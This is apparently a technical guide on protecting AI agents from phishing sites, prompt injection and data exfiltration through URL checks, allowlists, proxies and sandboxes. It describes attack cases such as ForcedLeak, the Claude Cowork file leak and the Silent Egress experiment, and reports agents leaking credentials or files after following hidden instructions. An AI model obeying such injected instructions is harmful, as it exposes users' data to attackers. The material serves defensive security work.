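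In the most recent large test on websites, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones so that agents could use them without moving real money. Each scam site showed a clear warning sign, such as an unexplained fee, before the final step. Six models completed nearly all the tasks on legitimate sites. On the scam sites, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of taking the harmful final step, at 11% of attempts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest, at 35%.

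The agents seem to have judged these sites mostly by their content. Hiding the URL made little difference, and only 3.2% of the responses that identified a scam relied on the URL alone. Judging by content works when a page contains something odd, but it offers little protection against a convincing copy of a real login page, where the address may be the only thing wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues tested that situation with eight kinds of deceptive address or connection. The results below are for three of the models when the user had asked the agent to sign in.

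| What was wrong | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right host, but an unencrypted connection | 90.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Right name, wrong ending | 43.8% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Numeric address instead of a name | 34.4% | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Page and host name different services | 25.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% |
| Service's name used as a subdomain of another domain | 21.9% | 9.4% | 40.6% |
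| Similar-looking character | 15.6% | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| One-letter misspelling | 9.4% | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Certificate warning before the login form | 9.4% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

*Share of cases in which the agent submitted account information.*

The first row differs from the others because the host is correct and the danger is that someone on the network could read or alter the traffic. Excluding those cases lowers Sonnet 5's overall rate from 19.9% to about 10%. The other rows show that a model may spot a misspelling and still miss a wrong domain ending, so success against one kind of lookalike domain is weak evidence of success against the rest.

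Models often recognise a scam and continue anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked agents directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 sessions with four older models on 91 false sites and 10 harmless ones. Even when instructed to stop and reflect before submitting anything, agents that had called a site suspicious still gave it highly sensitive data, such as a password or card number, in 35.9% of sessions. The researchers conclude that a defence has to intercept the submission rather than wait for the model to object.

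A warning is still worth adding. In tests on three models, Wu and colleagues found that one sentence about possible scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points and completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. The models were still deceived often enough to justify checks in ordinary software.

### Fixed addresses and exact comparison

The most reliable arrangement is for the operator to store the service's address in the configuration, so that the model never chooses it. For example, the operator can give the model a tool for looking up invoices, where the model supplies the invoice number and the software supplies the host. The model then cannot misspell or invent a host name, and an injected instruction cannot substitute another host. However, this arrangement does not suit an agent that has to browse freely, and it does not catch a mistake in the configuration or a permitted domain that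 has since expired.

If an agent has to use a URL from elsewhere, software should compare the URL's registrable domain with the one on record. A registrable domain is a public suffix, such as `.com` or `.co.uk`, plus the one label before it. The software needs an up-to-date list of these suffixes because the name alone doesn't show that `.co.uk` is a suffix and not somebody's domain. The two domains must match in full. Claude Code's flaw arose because it checked only the beginning of a name.

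Software, rather than the model, should make this comparison. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 older models on the addresses of known malicious sites, with reassuring words in the parts of the URL that a site's owner can choose freely. Between 32.9% and 99.9% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Software that compares only the registrable domain ignores those words.

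Suppose a company has recorded `supplier.example` as its supplier's domain and requires an encrypted connection. A user asks the agent to fetch an invoice, and the checker receives four addresses. All four are invented and use domain endings reserved for examples and testing.

| Address | Registrable domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `https://billing.supplier.example/invoices` | `supplier.example` | Accept |
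| `https://supplier.example.accounts.test/invoices` | `accounts.test` | Refuse, different domain |
| `https://supplier-billing.example/invoices` | `supplier-billing.example` | Refuse, different domain |
| `http://billing.supplier.example/invoices` | `supplier.example` | Refuse, unencrypted |

The first address is on the supplier's own domain, while the second only puts the supplier's name in front of another party's domain. The third is the sort of name a model might invent. It may belong to nobody, to an attacker or to the supplier, but the checker can reject it without establishing which, because the name is not on record. If the supplier uses it, a member of staff can confirm that through a known contact and add it to the record.

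The fourth address shows why the checker must examine the scheme as well as the name. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents the official domain and told them to compare it before signing in. Claude Sonnet 5's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 12.5%, and the model completed more genuine tasks. One-eighth (12.5%) of the deceptive cases used the right host over an unencrypted connection, so the remaining leaks may all have come from those cases. Sonnet 5's leak rate was also 12.5% when a tool compared the URL for it.

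If the server replies with a redirect, the software has to run the check again on the new address before following it.

An exact match on the registrable domain can still be too broad. The phishing page that Perplexity returned was on Google Sites, so its registrable domain was Google's own `google.com`. On a service where anyone can publish, the record has to include the full host name and often the start of the path. Even then, a match doesn't show that the page is harmless.

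Some email filters compare the sender's domain with the domains of the links in the message. This check needs no record of the right address, but it only tests whether two things the sender supplied match. It can also perform better in testing than in use. In the benchmark used for *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, so the check produced few false alarms. It produced many more on legitimate emails that linked to other domains.

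### Verified directories

Checking an address against a record is only as reliable as the record. Suitable records include a company's list of approved suppliers, its staff directory and the addresses saved in a password manager. Each entry should come from a source the service controls, such as a signed contract, and include the date it was last confirmed. The agent should not be able to add or change entries based on something it has read, because an attacker could then supply both the false address and the record that approves it.

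The same method works for people. The message that obtained the access keys in Varonis's test came from an outside Gmail account. Software that compared the full sender address with the staff directory would have found no match, however urgent the message sounded. This check would not have detected a message from a colleague's account that an attacker had taken over.

A directory can also help the agent finish the job, since the user may still have a real bill to pay after a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would ignore a phishing link and use their records to sign in at the genuine address instead. GPT-5-mini, the best of the seven models, did so in only 27.7% of cases. It succeeded in 38.1% of cases when its records held the full sign-in address, and in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. It therefore makes sense for a checker to return the approved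 address along with its refusal.

Directories are weakest for services that nobody involved has dealt with before. A company can list its suppliers and its bank, but a shopping agent may have to assess an unfamiliar shop, and the operator then has only indirect evidence that the address belongs to the shop.

### Unresolved and newly registered names

An unregistered domain name is harmless at first because there is no host to contact, but it becomes dangerous if the agent saves it in a program, a document or its memory and somebody registers it later. When a lookup fails, the software should report the failure, stop the model from trying variations and keep the address out of anything the agent saves. Unit 42's unresolved URLs suggest that failed lookups could be common if a model writes addresses from memory.

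If a name does resolve, the software can look up its registration date and refuse it if it is too recent, say less than 30 days old. This helps against phantom domains because a recent registration is itself a warning sign, so the check works even if nobody has reported a crime. It would have refused both postal-service names when the attackers first used them.

An attacker can get past a minimum domain age by waiting. The fake bank domain in Unit 42's study had supported a campaign for nearly a year, so an age check would have accepted it for most of that time. The check also misses phishing pages on old, shared domains such as Google Sites, and genuine sites that an attacker has broken into. Some registries do not publish registration dates. Genuine new businesses have new domains, so a person should be able to approve an exception.

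### Reputation feeds

Reputation feeds list sites that users, companies or automated scanners have identified as harmful. Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome and other browsers consult, is the best known. A match is a good reason to refuse an address, but the absence of a match is weak evidence that the address is safe.

*ReDence* (2026) compared four protection systems on scam sites that its researchers had found. Google Safe Browsing initially detected 16.3% of the sites and Malwarebytes Browser Guard 16.0%. Together, the four systems detected 61.2% of the 934 sites that stole login details, but only 17.4% of the other 3,108. These systems therefore help an agent that shops less than one that mainly signs in to accounts.

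Reports also take time. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average. The Wells Fargo page in Guardio's test had been online for several days without being flagged. A newly registered phantom domain has no history for a feed to report, so an operator who treats "not listed" as "safe" will approve it. Combining a feed with an age limit is better because the limit covers some of the period before the first report.

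### Sign-in methods tied to the genuine domain

Some sign-in methods check the address without having to judge whether the page looks genuine. A password manager can fill in a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it, so it offers nothing on a lookalike site. Passkeys enforce a similar rule cryptographically.

This protection disappears if the model can read the password and type it into a form. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, agents received the account details directly, and after logging in at a false site they often gave the site identity and financial information too. A domain-bound method has to keep the secret from the model and release it only through software that checks the domain.

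Password managers and passkeys also don't protect tasks that require no sign-in, such as placing a guest order at a fake shop. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. For such purchases, Wu and colleagues suggest checking the terms of the transaction before the agent takes the final step, because agents often treated the user's request, or a spending limit, as permission to accept whatever fee or payee the site introduced.

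## Choosing and maintaining the list of permitted destinations

Someone has to decide which services an agent may contact, and an allowlist records that decision. Checking an address can confirm that it belongs to the service it names, but not that the agent should be allowed to contact that service. The allowlist matters most when other defences have failed, because a model that obeys an injected instruction still cannot send data to a host outside the list. Proxies and sandboxes enforce the list, but they can't correct a bad entry. In both ForcedLeak and the Claude Cowork file leak, the data left through a destination on the list.

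### Starting from the agent's job

Coding agents usually come with a ready-made list. Cloud tasks in OpenAI's coding agent Codex have no internet access by default, according to the documentation page *Agent internet access*. A user who turns it on can start from an empty list, allow every domain, or choose a preset of 71 domains, which covers package sources for more than a dozen programming languages and several versions of Linux. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar default list for Claude Code's cloud service, with package registries, GitHub and cloud companies' developer tools. Users can also choose no access, full access or a custom list.

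A preset list has to suit thousands of projects, so it is longer than any one of them needs. An operator protecting sensitive data should start with an empty list and describe the job in a sentence or two. The trial run that checks the source-and-sink inventory also shows which hosts the job contacts, and the operator can add only the ones the job fails without. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error.

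Installing software before the agent starts can also shorten the list. Codex runs its setup scripts with full internet access before handing control to the agent, so the agent's list needs no entries for downloading software that those scripts can install.

One list for the whole company would have to include every host that any agent needs. In Claude Code's cloud service, each environment has its own list, so a team can give its documentation agent and its build agent different lists. However, administrators cannot push a single list to every member's environments. They can offer a shared environment, but members can still create their own, so a review has to cover those too.

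### Exact names and wildcards

A wildcard entry such as `*.supplier.example` permits every host name under a domain. This is reasonable if one organisation controls all of those names, but cloud companies let customers create host names under the companies' own domains. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, describes developers who permit everything under `amazonaws.com` so that an agent can reach one storage area at Amazon Web Services. Any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create a matching host. Microsoft's Azure works in a similar way. The remedy is to list the exact host that the task uses.

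The advice also applies to a domain with a single, trustworthy owner. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, asks customers to list its exact host names because a wildcard would permit more of its subdomains than its tool needs.

Products interpret entries differently. In GitHub's agent workflows, the plain entry `api.example.com` also matches subdomains, according to the company's *Network Permissions*. In Claude Code's cloud environments, an entry covers subdomains only if it starts with `*.`. An administrator who copies a list from one product to another may therefore permit more than intended. Requesting a subdomain that should be blocked is a quick way to check.

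Listing exact hostnames does not help much if outsiders can publish on a permitted host. PromptArmor cites GitHub and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, as examples. Developers have good reasons to permit both, but anyone can open an account and publish there. An injected instruction could make an agent post private data where strangers can read it, and the agent could also pick up further instructions from a stranger's page. Google's host for documents has a related problem because it also serves forms, which anyone can create to collect submissions.

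### Separating reading from writing

If a task only requires downloads, the operator can forbid uploads. Every web request has a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or POST, which sends data. Codex can limit an agent to GET and two similar methods, blocking those that send or change data. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes a sandbox policy that lets only two named programs use GitHub's programming interface, with read-only access. Salesforce's list can permit links to a domain without permitting images from it.

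This restriction reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a URL can carry data out. PromptArmor also points out that some services accept submissions through GET requests.

Rules tied to a particular service can be much more precise. Claude Code's cloud service sends GitHub operations through a separate proxy, which lets the agent push changes only to the branch it is working on. Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session. Allowing or blocking a host name could not enforce either limit. The agent can still read files from other public repositories because those files come from a different host that is on the default list.

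### Claude Cowork: the right host and the wrong account

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own, which could contact only a short list of hosts. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed a way to send documents out despite this restriction. Willison (2026) called the method a "creative workaround" in a post of the same title on 14 January.

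In the demonstration, a user gave the agent a file that contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and uploaded another of the user's files to Anthropic's own service. The network control let the request through because Cowork needs that service to function. But Anthropic serves all its customers from the same host, and the request carried a credential for someone else's account, so the file went to that account. The agent did not need the user's approval at any point.

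PromptArmor used Haiku, one of the smaller Claude models, but a similar test succeeded against Opus 4.5, which resists injection better. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Anthropic then carried the flaw into Cowork, a product meant for people with less technical knowledge.

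Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the eventual fix. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session token, a temporary credential issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch material itself. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

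Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the list as a grant of capabilities, though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) says that a permitted domain "grants access to every function reachable through it". If a service accepts uploads from many customers, the operator therefore needs to restrict which accounts the agent can use, as well as which hosts it can reach. Without such an account control, the operator should assume that an agent allowed to upload to the service could upload to anyone's account.

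### ForcedLeak: a permitted domain that expired

An entry can also become unsafe without any change to the list. ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's sales records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts an enquiry form on a company's website and saves what visitors write. Researchers at Noma Security submitted a form with an instruction in its description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent also followed the instruction and leaked customer data through the address of a remote image, the same route as in the sales assistant example.

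Salesforce's content security policy, a list of hosts from which a page may load material in the browser, should have prevented this theft by blocking an image from an unknown host. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports Noma's view that the theft would have been impossible without a way around the policy. Noma found one because the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. The domain was available for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

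Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. The fix took effect on 8 September, six weeks after the report, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. The flaw was rated critical, scoring 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. An attacker would have needed very little money to buy the domain, and the victim's employee only had to do an ordinary part of the job.

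To fix the problem, Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports, and began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs on its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that an administrator must approve outside domains in advance and that Salesforce blocks links to any others. In the Agentforce chat window, the software replaces an unapproved URL with a short placeholder before the reply appears, so the browser does not request it. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* found that this also covers URLs inside page code and styling.

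Regaining one expired domain does not protect against the next one to expire, and strictly enforcing the list does not help if it contains an expired domain. Customers now have the same maintenance problem, because their administrators decide what goes on Trusted URLs. Each entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, so agents can also reach a domain that someone approved for an ordinary web page.

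A list of URLs covers only some of the ways data can leave. PromptArmor notes that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as human approval. In April 2026, seven months after enforcement began, Capsule Security reported another Agentforce flaw that let attackers extract data through public forms. Salesforce has since patched it, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026).

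### Questions to ask about each domain

PromptArmor's guide suggests checking who controls a domain and whether an attacker could receive data through it. ForcedLeak is a reason to also consider who might own the domain in the future. An operator can use these three checks to assess a candidate domain as follows.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish there? | Only the service's own staff | Anyone with an account |
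| Who can read what the agent writes there? | Only the operator's own staff | The public or other customers |
| Whose credentials does it accept? | Only the operator's, or a proxy checks the account | Any customer's |
| Who will own the name next year? | A known party with a reason to renew it | Nobody can say |

Few useful services pass all four tests. A package registry fails the publishing test, but a programming task may be impossible without it. In that case, the operator can allow only downloads and fix the package versions in advance. A file-sharing service that fails the tests for both readers and credentials is harder to justify, because an attacker could use it to receive data directly. If the task needs only a few files from the service, a person can supply them, and the operator can leave the host off the list.

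The list should record each destination's purpose, access limits, owner and review date. A full entry for an invoice service might read: `api.supplier.example`; invoice lookups for the accounts agent; read-only; company account only; owner, head of purchasing; contract ends 30 June; next review 1 June. The owner must say whether the agent still needs the host. The review date should fall before the contract or domain registration ends. If the company owns the domain, whoever decides not to renew it should first remove it from every list.

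Some products can store this information with each entry. In Salesforce, a Trusted URL has a description field, which can hold the owner and review date. It also has a switch that disables the entry without deleting it. An administrator who doesn't know why a domain is on the list can switch off its entry and see whether anything stops working. If nobody claims the domain within a set time, the administrator can delete the entry.

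Operators can use logs to find where the list needs updating. OpenAI (2026) allows its own employees' Codex agents to reach expected destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the rules still need adjustment. If people approve a host every day, it is probably worth assessing and adding permanently. A host that no agent has contacted for months is a candidate for removal.

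A reviewer who reads only the list of allowed domains may miss some of the agent's connections. Claude Code's cloud service, for instance, routes connectors, which link the agent to outside services, through Anthropic's servers, so their hosts don't have to be on the list.

### Cutting a ten-entry list for one coding task

Suppose an agent has to upgrade one Python library in a company's repository, run the tests and propose the change for review. The platform copies the repository into the agent's environment before the agent starts, and returns the finished work through a separate channel limited to that repository. The environment's list of permitted destinations still has ten entries from earlier projects.

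| Entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pypi.org` | Keep, read-only | The installer looks up Python packages here |
| `*.pythonhosted.org` | Narrow to `files.pythonhosted.org`, read-only | The package files come from this one host |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Remove | The project contains no JavaScript, and anyone can publish here |
| `github.com` | Remove | The agent already has the code and returns its work through the other channel |
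| `raw.githubusercontent.com` | Remove | The task needs none of the files here, and strangers can publish them |
| `docs.google.com` | Remove | A person can paste the relevant page into the request, and the host also serves strangers' forms |
| `google.com` | Remove | The task needs no web search |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Remove | Setup can copy in the test data, and any Amazon customer can create a matching host |
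| `ubuntu.com` | Remove | Setup installs the system software before the agent starts |
| `cdn.old-supplier.example` | Remove | The contract has ended, and nobody knows who will renew the domain |

Two exact hosts remain. Both are on the list that Anthropic publishes for another of its products, which gives their purpose as Python packages. A different installation method could change which hosts are needed. NVIDIA's policy for Python also permits several GitHub hosts and a download site, because some tools fetch Python itself from them. An operator who uses such a tool can either add those hosts or move the download to the setup stage.

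The agent can still install a malicious package, because anyone can publish to PyPI, the registry behind both hosts. A company can reduce that risk by running a mirror, an internal copy that holds only approved packages, and listing it in place of the public hosts. In Claude Science, another Anthropic product, configuring a Python mirror automatically removes the public Python hosts from the list. But Anthropic notes that a member or an administrator can add them back, so an operator who relies on the mirror should check that nobody has.

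### Blocked work and extra prompts

A list this short will sometimes block legitimate work. If the library's tests contact a host the trial run missed, they fail until someone investigates. Salesforce's enforcement could disrupt agents that display images from outside domains, link to another company's documentation or send customers to a feedback form. Administrators had to find those uses and approve the domains before the deadline, or the links would stop working.

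Asking the user each time instead of refusing avoids some of this disruption, but prompts become less useful when they are frequent. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, OpenAI objects to lists of trusted sites for a similar reason, because users learn to ignore the friction. Salesforce still began requiring confirmation in August 2025 for actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Those prompts are easier to defend, because users can usually tell whether they wanted an order cancelled but may not know whether an unfamiliar host is safe.

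Firm limits can also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets the agent write freely in its working folder but denies network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure covers the whole sandbox, so it doesn't show how much the network rule contributed.

A list of permitted destinations helps most when neither the user nor the model notices anything wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine steps, a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that the model's defences had little to detect because the instruction came from the user, and that only limits on file and network access would have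 stopped the transfer. A list based on the destinations the agent needed for its job would not have included that address.

How to handle an unlisted host depends on who is using the agent. A developer may be able to judge a request for a new package source, so asking the user for approval can work if such requests are rare. Anthropic argues that where users lack the expertise to judge an exception, administrators should set a limit that is always on. The agent can then report which host it needed and why, and the list's owner can assess the request after the task has stopped, without the pressure of a task waiting for approval.

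## Enforcing the list at the network

A list of permitted destinations works only if software blocks every other destination, even after the model has accepted an attacker's instruction. Developers usually enforce the list by running the agent's programs in a sandbox with no direct network connection. The programs can reach the network only through a proxy, which connects to listed hosts on their behalf and refuses all others. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so programs inside cannot change what it does.

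### A sandbox with one exit

Claude Code's sandbox relies on operating system features. On Linux, each command runs in a network namespace (a separate view of the network) with no outside connection. On macOS, the system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The sandbox connects to the proxy through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same computer.

Programs normally get a proxy's address from environment variables, which are settings they read when they start. Many programs ignore these variables. On an ordinary computer, they would connect directly, unchecked. In Claude Code's sandbox, their connections fail, even if the host is on the list. Anthropic says this affects most database drivers and plain `ssh`, a tool for logging in to other computers. The failures may annoy developers, but a restriction that depended on programs using these variables would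 not stop a malicious one.

Docker Sandboxes can avoid some of these failures. It runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two kinds of proxy on the user's computer, both applying the same rules. Programs set up for a proxy use a forward proxy, and a transparent proxy catches connections from the rest. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM, so Docker relies on the virtual machine's boundary rather than on limits inside it.

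Refusal by default also has to cover failures. OpenAI's Codex blocks a connection if the name lookup fails or times out. On macOS, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, it refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen policy. Claude Code, by contrast, runs commands without the sandbox if a sandbox component is missing, unless the `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting is on. Administrators who require the sandbox should turn on that setting.

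Network limits also depend on file limits. A program that can edit the agent's settings can add its own domains to the list, or install something that runs later without restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox therefore stops commands from writing to the files that hold its settings. A user who switches off file isolation and keeps only the network rules loses this protection.

### Lookups, internal addresses and redirects

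A name lookup is outgoing traffic, so a sandbox that lets programs query any name server does not fully restrict what they can send. Docker's sandboxes send lookups to an internal resolver that applies the network policy. In Claude Code's sandbox, the proxy does the lookup, and only after checking that the list allows the name. Programs in that sandbox cannot send UDP, the protocol lookups normally use.

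The numeric address needs a separate check, because a permitted name could resolve to an address inside the operator's systems. Loopback addresses refer to the computer itself, private addresses to an internal network, and link-local addresses to the immediate network segment. On many cloud platforms, the link-local address `169.254.169.254` belongs to the metadata service, which can give programs temporary credentials as well as other information about the machine they run on.

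Codex blocks all three kinds of address by default, even if the name is on the list, and so does Docker, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. Claude Code refuses a name that resolves only to loopback, link-local or other addresses of the user's own machine, but it permits a listed name that resolves to a private address, because companies often want agents to reach internal services. Before version 2.1.284, its proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name returned. The check still does not apply when a company routes traffic through its own upstream proxy, because the upstream proxy does the lookup. That proxy then needs its own rule against internal addresses.

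A domain name can also resolve to a different address between the check and the connection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the company's protection against this "best-effort" and says it reduces the risk without eliminating it. A complete fix would have the software connect to the address it checked, without a second lookup. For anyone who expects hostile name servers, OpenAI advises adding controls at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

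Redirects are easier to handle if the program that follows them is inside the sandbox. Suppose the agent upgrading a Python library requests a package from `files.pythonhosted.org`, one of its two permitted hosts, and the server redirects it to `downloads.example`. The installer has to open a new connection through the proxy, which refuses because the second name is not on the list. The proxy doesn't need to detect the redirect. If `downloads.example` were on the list but its owner had pointed it at the metadata service, the address check would block the connection.

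A tool outside the sandbox does not get this protection automatically. If a page fetcher on a vendor's server follows redirects itself, its developer has to make it repeat both the name check and the address check before each new connection.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares restrictions at the network with instructions to the model. The eBay researchers built an agent that automatically loads any web address in a user's message and can make further web requests. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page that contained an instruction to send a secret from the model's context to a host the researchers controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared, for example in the page's title or body, and whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects.

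The agent sent a request to the researchers' host in 423 of 480 runs, or 88% (about 89% in the abstract). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so checking the answer would have missed them. The success rate was almost the same for direct visits (88%) and redirected ones (89%). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the host.

The team then repeated one version of the attack, with the instruction in the page's body, against different defences.

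| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Screening for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on outgoing URLs | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values in URLs | 0% | 0% |
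| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

*Share of 30 runs for each defence.*

The allowlist row shows the clearest result. The model obeyed the attacker in all 30 runs, but no data got out. This follows from the design, since the researchers chose a host that was clearly not on the list. It confirms that the allowlist's blocking works regardless of what the model does, but not that an allowlist stops every leak. Lan and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a hacked legitimate site or a permitted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

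The warning helped somewhat, but the tags alone made no difference. When the tags were added to the warning, leaks fell from 20 runs to 17, too small a difference to show that the tags helped. The paper calls the address screen "redirect detection", but the screen checks URLs for suspicious features and does not follow redirects. This part of the experiment did not use redirects either.

The rows for the two content filters are hard to interpret. A filter that examines a finished request should not affect how often the model tries to send one, yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking values when monitoring is active, but doesn't explain how the model could have detected the filter.

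The experiment used one small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The researchers put the secret directly in its context and gave it only minimal standing instructions, both of which made leaks more likely. The attacks were simple, and more elaborate ones might have succeeded more often. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they did not test any. Most of the models in Zscaler's later test refused to follow hidden payment instructions, so the 88% is a poor estimate for current agents. The allowlist result is more likely to carry over to other models, because a proxy applies the list the same way whichever model wrote the request.

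### Filtering by name or inspecting the contents

An encrypted connection hides the page's path, the account and the type of request from the proxy. The proxy must therefore decrypt the traffic to enforce read-only access to a service or to allow only the company's own account there.

To do this, the proxy presents its own certificate to the program in place of the real server's. It decrypts the request, applies its rules, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The program accepts this certificate only if an administrator has configured it to trust the proxy's certificate authority. The proxy must verify the real server's certificate, because the program no longer receives it.

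Decryption reduces privacy because the proxy handles passwords, messages and source code in readable form. Anyone who gains control of the proxy can read them, and careless logging can preserve them. An attacker who obtains the authority's signing key can impersonate other sites to any program that trusts that authority. These risks are greater for a personal browsing agent, whose traffic may include medical or banking pages, than for an agent that only downloads software packages.

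Decrypting traffic at the proxy also breaks some programs. Applications that use certificate pinning accept only particular certificates and reject the proxy's substitute. An earlier version of Docker's product, described in Docker's *Network policies*, had a bypass for these applications. The product still applied rules about names and ports to the bypassed hosts, but did not inspect their traffic. On macOS, some tools written in Go can fail certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox. For companies that run their own decrypting proxy, Anthropic's remedy is a setting that weakens network isolation.

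Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting makes it decrypt traffic to add credentials, but does not add content filtering. According to an unofficial guide, *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's proxy can decrypt connections as one of its policy options. Docker's proxy also decrypts traffic, according to an article on Docker's website. Docker's earlier documentation described a proxy that decrypted traffic by default but did not inspect its content, so an operator who reads that a proxy "terminates TLS" should ask which checks it then performs.

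Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker all acknowledge that filtering by name has gaps, but decrypting everything is a heavy burden for many operators. A reasonable compromise is to filter all connections by name and decrypt only those to hosts where the rule depends on the account, the path or the type of request. Decryption makes sense for a host that anyone can upload to, but probably not for one that only serves one supplier's documentation.

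### Claude Code, Codex and Docker compared

The table compares the three products as their makers documented them between June and December 2026. The Codex column covers the version that runs on a user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Sandbox off; empty list once it is on | Sandbox on, network off | MicroVM; the user chooses a network preset |
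| Unlisted host | Usually asks; a strict setting refuses | Refuses if the proxy is on | Refuses, except under the Open preset |
| Internal addresses | Refuses the machine itself and link-local addresses | Refuses by default | Refuses by default |
| UDP | Refuses | Can pass through the proxy | Off by default |
| Encrypted contents | Not decrypted by default | Decryption available | Proxy decrypts web traffic |
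| Outside the sandbox | Web and file tools, hooks, local MCP servers | Connectors, MCP servers, browser and computer use | MCP servers |
| Who can add a domain | The user, unless administrators lock the list | The user, unless administrators lock the list | The user or an add-on kit; an organisation's policy replaces the user's rules |

Codex has the safest default because its commands cannot use the network until someone changes the configuration. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets. Open allows all destinations, Balanced allows a ready-made list, and Locked Down blocks everything until the user permits it. Locked Down even blocks the model provider's host, so the agent cannot work until the user adds it.

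The Balanced list includes some broad entries. Docker warns that `*.googleapis.com` covers many services besides AI, and recent versions also permit every storage address under Microsoft's `*.blob.core.windows.net`. PromptArmor's objection to wildcards on cloud storage therefore applies to this preset.

### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, which an agent uses to run programs, and the processes those commands start. The WebFetch tool follows separate permission rules, so the agent may still be able to reach a domain that isn't on the sandbox's list. Hooks and local MCP servers both have the user's full access. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, and local MCP servers are programs that give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A company that connects an agent to its customer database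 through a local MCP server cannot rely on the shell sandbox to limit what the server contacts.

Codex's permission profiles similarly govern only local commands. Connectors, MCP servers, browser control and cloud tasks have their own controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to set network access according to where each tool connection runs. Each tool needs a control at the place it connects from, whether that is the developer's environment or a vendor's server.

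Docker's microVM contains the whole agent, including the built-in tools that Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic similarly recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine for users who want one boundary around everything. But MCP servers remain outside Docker's boundary. Local ones run directly on the user's computer, and Docker says to treat them as trusted parts of that computer.

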